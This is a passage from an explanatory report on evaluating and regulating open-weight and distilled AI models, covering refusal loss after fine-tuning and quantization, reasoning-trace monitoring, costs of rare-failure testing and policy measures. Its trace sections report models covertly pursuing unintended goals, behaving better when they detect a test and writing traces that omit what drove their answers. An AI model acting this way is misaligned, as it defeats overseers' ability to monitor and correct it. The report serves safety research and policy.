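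One of the eight was the base model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, so it is not a fine-tuned copy in the ordinary sense. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The spread matters more than the average. One copy lost 14.2 points, while another gained 6.2. A copy whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so a copy's label is a poor guide to its behavior. The fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model showed no average loss. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented copies, and the thousands of others may be worse.

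Compression is an even more common change, because it lets a model fit on a laptop or phone. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed copies of six small models. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Someone who checked only answer quality would have approved all nine. Seven of them were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that store each parameter in 4 bits. In copies made with a third method at 5 bits or more, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points.

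Quantizing different models to the same number of bits can affect their safety differently. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. When given the first few words of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2 percent of requests, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreaks, down from 45.0 percent. It had become more cautious in general, since it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The third model showed no significant change.

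Kadadekar had found that two other 4-bit copies of the same Llama model refused harmful requests about 21 and 23 points less often than the original. The prompts and the compression tools differed, and Kaya's experiments suggest that the tool matters. Kaya added random errors to the parameters, as large as those from the 4-bit rounding, and on average they hardly changed behavior. Reversing the actual rounding errors reversed their effect on behavior. The effect depends on exactly how a tool rounds each number, so someone has to test each compressed copy against its original.

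Hosts add further variation. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in late 2025 that differed in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors. The study did not measure safety, but a host that accepts only short texts will stop an agent's long attack early. How users reach a model matters for closed models too. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on identical biology prompts differed by up to 94.5 points between models, and the high rates came mainly from Anthropic's service. The paper attributes the difference more to how users reach the models than to the weights.

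*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, reports that refusals vary less within a model family than between families, even across several generations, and concludes that one version represents its relatives reasonably well. Those versions received similar safety training from their developers, so the finding is weak evidence about copies that other people have fine-tuned, compressed or distilled.

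Testers sometimes don't know which version of a model they tested. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models through a hosting company without recording the exact revision or the compression. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a better example because it stated the precision used, one byte per parameter. CAISI chose that precision because Z.ai appeared to serve the model that way. CAISI also warned that tests of hosted versions might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

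Nobody can fully test thousands of copies, but a quick first check could show which ones need full testing. Kadadekar measured how much the wording of a model's refusals changed after compression. This check flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline copy, and cleared about half of the 45 copies. Kadadekar tuned the check on the same models, so it may work less well on others.

### Hidden traces and outside testers

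A reasoning trace can reveal things about a test that the answers do not. OpenAI and the safety testing group Apollo Research trained two models to stop covertly pursuing goals they were not supposed to have. In one comparison, such behavior fell from about 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the traces showed that the models often recognized they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made the models behave better. Someone who saw only the answers could have credited the training with the whole improvement.

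In OpenAI's tests, monitors given only a model's actions and final answers were also far worse at detecting misbehavior than monitors given its reasoning trace. OpenAI compared its own models with three from other developers that show their full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Many providers now show only summaries of a model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. A summary can leave out the passage where a model writes that a task looks like a test. Altered traces could be worse for evaluators. One proposed defense deletes plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks first, the sentences an evaluator would most want to read. If a second model rewrites the whole trace, an outsider may be studying the second model's version of the reasoning, not the original.

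A few independent groups get more access and information than the public does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. For that review, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5.

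Other researchers depend on what developers publish. OpenAI has released many of its tests for monitoring traces so that other developers can report results on the same scale. But academics can't read the full traces of most leading closed models without an agreement, which the developer can decline to offer. CAISI didn't need permission to test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Outsiders can therefore examine open-weight models more thoroughly than the stronger closed ones.

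A provider can let evaluators see full traces while protecting them from rivals, by sharing them with a small number of named organizations under contract and watching for leaks. Some risk remains, since 1,000 well-chosen traces were enough to teach a student model a good deal of mathematics, but it is much smaller than the risk of showing the traces to millions of anonymous customers.

### Whether an imitated trace explains the answer

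Even a complete trace may not be "faithful," meaning that it may not reflect what led the model to its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and checking whether the trace mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39 percent.

Distillation gives two more reasons to doubt that a model's reasoning trace is faithful. Developers usually keep a teacher's trace if the final answer is correct, whether or not the trace is faithful, so a student can learn from traces that leave out a hint the teacher used. Small students also tend to pick up a teacher's phrasing more readily than its reasoning, so a student may write "let me check this" without checking anything.

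For similar reasons, researchers worry that rewarding a model for the content of its reasoning trace may teach it to write traces that look good. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some traces in training and investigated the effects. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it. Training a student model on a teacher's text shapes the student's traces even more directly than grading does.

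Student models that learned from full solutions did far better at mathematics than those that learned from the answers alone, so the intermediate steps in the imitated traces must have helped. But a trace can be necessary for reaching the answer and still omit something that influenced it. For example, a student might need every line of its arithmetic, yet its trace might leave out that it chose the method because of a hint.

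There is little direct evidence about student models. OpenAI's comparison included only one, a small model whose results could be due to distillation, size or something else. Researchers could run a better experiment by training one copy of a base model by distillation and another by reinforcement learning, then giving both the same questions with hints. They could compare how often each model's traces mention using the hints. They could also change a number halfway through each trace and see whether the final answer changes to match.

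Until someone does this, a student's trace that describes a plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but one that describes only honest work is less useful for ruling out cheating, because the student may have copied how honest work sounds.

### Rare failures become affordable to find

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests would do it about 100 times a day if it handled a million. The number of runs a tester needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure is:

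runs = log(0.05) / log(1 − failure rate) ≈ 3 / failure rate

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 runs. The table shows the cost at the price of one long answer from DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, and at what AISI paid per task in its hacking tests:

| Run | Cost of one run | Cost of 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, one 20,000-token answer | $0.073 | $2,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking task | $0.28 | $8,400 |
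| GLM-5.2, hacking task | $6.12 | $184,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, hacking task | $15.17 | $455,000 |

A university group could afford the first two, but only a large organization could afford the last. The saving applies only to testing the cheap model, though, because running V4 Pro 30,000 times provides very little evidence about how often Opus fails.

Ordinary tests fall far short of these numbers. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, each model usually attempted each task ten times. If a model never fails a task in ten runs, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Ten runs are enough to estimate what a model can usually do, which was the report's purpose, but they would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

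Even when answers are cheap to generate, someone has to check them for failures. If a person spent $2 worth of time on each of 30,000 answers, checking them would cost $60,000, compared with $2,200 to generate them. Testers therefore use another model as a grader, but graders make mistakes. If 0.01 percent of the answers are failures, 30,000 answers will contain about three, and a grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers will add about 300 false alarms. Graders can also be inconsistent. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on how the grader's instructions were worded. A grader that unreliable is of little use for measuring a rate of 0.01 percent, although it can pick out answers for people to read.

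The choice of prompts also matters, because running one prompt 30,000 times measures how often the model fails on that prompt but misses failures that only an unusual request would trigger.

### What open weights add

Testers who have the weights can also repeat a run exactly. When Kaya set two models to always choose the most likely token and regenerated 100 replies from each, every reply matched the first version token for token. Exact repetition lets a tester who finds a rare failure change one thing at a time to look for the cause. This is harder with a hosted model, because the host may update it without notice and other requests in the batch may affect the output. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a test for batch effects that fixes how the model picks tokens and varies only the serving conditions.

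Repeating tests also helps separate real changes from chance. Kaya's 8-bit copies gave harmful replies about as often overall as the originals, but the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of requests. So if a model answers one request it used to refuse, that is weak evidence that its safeguards have worsened.

Researchers who have the weights can also look inside the model. Kaya's experiment with reversed rounding errors would have been impossible through a paid interface. But inspection cannot yet replace tests of behavior. Kadadekar tried four internal measurements, including one of the activity pattern associated with refusing, and none reliably identified the dangerous copies. Kaya found that compression shifted the same kind of pattern whether or not a copy's behavior had changed.

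### What a safety claim has to state

A developer that calls a model safe should give enough detail for a reader to tell when the claim stops applying. A useful claim might read like this (the model and results are invented):

> We finished testing version 2.1 of the model on 1 December 2026, stored at 8 bits and run on our own servers. With filters on, it completed none of 50 attack tasks in 20 attempts at each. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, which cost about $40 at that day's prices. With filters off, it completed four of the tasks, and its success rate was still rising at the token limit.

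The last sentence is the most important one for an open-weight model, because users can run the model without filters. If the success rate is still rising at the budget limit, the result is a minimum, and the developer should estimate what a larger budget would achieve. In a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposed that developers' policies for dangerous capabilities also allow for realistic heavy use (Brown, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*).

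A safety claim must describe the version tested, including its compression, system instructions and filters, in enough detail for someone else to obtain or identify the same one. The claim does not extend to a student model distilled from that version or to a copy that someone else has fine-tuned. A developer that publishes its own compressed copies can test them before release and should report the results for each separately.

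A safety evaluation reflects the prices and attack methods known to the testers at the time. When either changes, the developer of a closed model can test again and adjust the safeguards. A developer that publishes weights has to judge before release how much cheaper the model might become to run and how much more skilled its users might get.

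## What can be done while the lag lasts

An ability that only a few closed models have today will probably appear in a downloadable model within a year. For hacking, the lag has recently been four to seven months. Governments and companies can try to lengthen the lag or use it to prepare. Measures to keep an ability scarce become less effective as prices fall and developers train other models on the outputs of stronger ones.

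### The lag as time to prepare

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and strengthening safeguards.

Toner replies that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Training a frontier model takes an enormous computing cluster, so a government has only a few companies to watch. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, gets cheaper every year, so the number of people to watch keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land,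 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

AISI also treats the lag as preparation time, at least for defenders who can use the best closed models. But the lag lasts only four to seven months. By convention, people who find a software flaw give its makers 90 days to fix it before publishing it, which alone takes up three of those months. Toner accepts that the lag may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She supports delaying open releases and testing models early, so that defenders know what to expect.

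### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to use the buffer in this way. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, so that they could find flaws in important software. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

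Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early in the 90-day window, and some fixes go unannounced. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The security firm VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws since then. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

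| Status | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn or duplicates | 247 | 2,073 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws in about two months, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The security expert Schneier had already complained about the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Claude also overstates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

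The ledger understates the project's success, though. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws Anthropic reports, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The head start has probably helped volunteers far less than it has helped companies that own their code and can pay people to repair it.

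Falling prices will widen the gap between finding software flaws and fixing them, because they make searching cheaper for attackers and defenders without giving maintainers more time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company found over 29,000 possible flaws and people checked about 6,000. At that pace, checking the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, which is several times as long as the lag.

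AI cannot yet take over the repairs either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without also changing how the software behaved. These were hard cases, and newer models now exist. Still, a fix that passes its tests but leaves the flaw open is worse than an obvious failure.

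### Identity checks and tiered access

According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals in October, creating three tiers of access. OpenAI runs a similar program for cybersecurity. Loosening safeguards only for verified customers lets defenders use abilities that would be dangerous to sell to everyone. This works only while those abilities exist solely in closed models, because attackers could use a downloadable model with the same abilities without being verified.

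Identity checks are also hard to carry out. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*), so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored access worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

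The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects that such an order could not have worked, because users can disguise their location and an American can pass a model's answers to anyone. It also argues that other countries learned from the episode not to depend on American models.

Checks on accounts may do more to slow distillation. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for the educational, research and startup accounts that distillers exploited most. Banning accounts had achieved little by itself, since one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company also stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which could let them extract a model's reasoning.

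There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation are working. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account of one model, but it suggests that providers can lengthen the lag somewhat.

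### Chip controls and the memorandum on distillation

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines these controls because it lets Chinese laboratories improve their models without doing all the computation themselves. It also argues that distillation makes the controls more necessary, since collecting a stronger model's output and training on it at large scale requires advanced chips.

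Both claims can be true, but for student models of different sizes. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs a large training cluster however good its data are, but a small one can be trained without one, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed with a 26-minute run. Toner likewise says chip controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can train frontier models.

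In November the Commerce Department extended the controls to overseas data centers, which Chinese companies had been using to access chips they could not import. The rule also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

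That change would raise the average lag from six months to nine for a developer whose models are three months behind at release. Other developers' releases would fill part of the gap, and shortages encourage developers to be more efficient. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion.

The government's policy on distillation is mostly a statement of intent. In NSTM-4, a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum commits the government to share information with AI companies, develop defenses with them and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable, but it imposes no penalties.

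A bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. It would require the government to name the companies responsible within 180 days and consider export restrictions on each, and it would let the president freeze their assets, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A House committee approved the bill in April, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Zhou reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation.

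Supporters such as the think tank IAPS want stronger measures, including a policy that links distillation to chip access (IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*). The Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly drafted law could criminalize ordinary benchmarking and research. Toner told senators in April that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She argued that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they burdened American companies or drew attention away from hacking and insider theft. She favors steps that also help against other threats, such as assuring companies that they can share information about attackers without breaking antitrust law.

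Penalties might deter future distillation campaigns, but they cannot take back abilities already gained. Just Security cites research that found other Chinese laboratories build on the accused companies' published methods and weights, so the abilities spread to companies that never sent Claude a request.

### Rules based on training compute

Under some laws, whether a model is regulated depends on how much computation went into training it. The most important of these, the European Union's AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks.

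The Act's preamble counts the computation for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning, as well as for pretraining. That appears to cover distillation, but it adds very little. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, with 4.3 billion tokens of examples and a teacher that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, one pass through the data comes to:

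training the student: 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20

generating the examples: 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 3 × 10^20

The total, about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, is roughly one nine-thousandth of the threshold. Training the student's base model also counts. Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, or 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which brings the finished student to only about a third of the threshold. The preamble does not mention the training of R1 and its base model, which made R1's traces valuable.

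Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. DeepSeek's distillation used about a thousandth of that threshold. A company could therefore turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoning model without taking on a provider's duties.

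A compute threshold works better for finding frontier developers than for finding distilled models, although a very large student model may cross it through its own pretraining. For distilled models, the threshold matters less than the Commission's power to designate models that fall below it, using criteria that include test results and the number of users.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later. A further gap, according to De Gregorio's *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is that many of the security measures regulators expect stop working once a developer gives up control of the weights.

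### Withholding the strongest weights

Developers can also choose not to publish their most capable models. This works only before release, and distillation weakens it because a student model can learn from a closed model's answers. But Toner told the senators that distillation cannot copy a whole model, and restricting access to vetted partners gives distillers fewer chances. If a developer's rivals keep publishing, its decision to hold back delays access only until one of their models is as good.

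Without published weights, people who use open-weight models would lose privacy, stability, low running costs and the freedom to adapt a model, all of which AISI counts among the benefits. Fable 5's customers lost access for more than two weeks in June, which could not have happened to someone running a downloaded model. Price competition among hosts and some safety research also depend on published weights.

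Some of these benefits don't depend on having the newest model. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can often manage with last year's model. Competition and safety research suffer more from the lag, because a rival that is a year behind puts less pressure on prices, and researchers can't look inside the newest models for new dangers.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes that evaluators decide at each level of capability whether a developer can release a model safely under current conditions. AISI considers two precautions especially important before release: removing dangerous material from the training data, and letting auditors with full access to the model measure the risk.

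A compulsory ban would be harder to justify and enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although nuclear weapons depend on a scarce physical material. The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models as of October, though Zhou describes restrictions on government purchases of them. Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to publish their models, and Amazon and the leading Chinese developers continue to do so.

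### Hardening society's defenses

Some defenses work regardless of who has access to a capable model. A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer got help from Claude, a downloaded distilled model or a textbook. Requiring a second proof of identity at login blocks many uses of a stolen password, even if the AI agent that stole it was cheap to run.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more companies develop it, and also obstructs beneficial uses. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of relying on export controls, reaches a similar conclusion. Toner's examples include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, stockpiling protective equipment,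 and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Anthropic recommends faster patching and protections that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time.

Better defenses cost money and take time, and many of the organizations that need them most have little of either. In late 2026 the work is under way but patchy. The NCSC is urging companies to fix familiar weaknesses, and OpenAI's subsidies for water utilities and community banks run for six months.

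In a hypothetical case, a utility needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems, and a model that can attack them becomes available to download after six. The utility is then exposed for a year. Export controls and limits on distillation that add three months to the lag would cut the exposure to nine months. Money and staff that let the utility finish in nine months would cut it to three, and the new systems would still protect it against the next model. Toner warns that even an urgent effort might fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.
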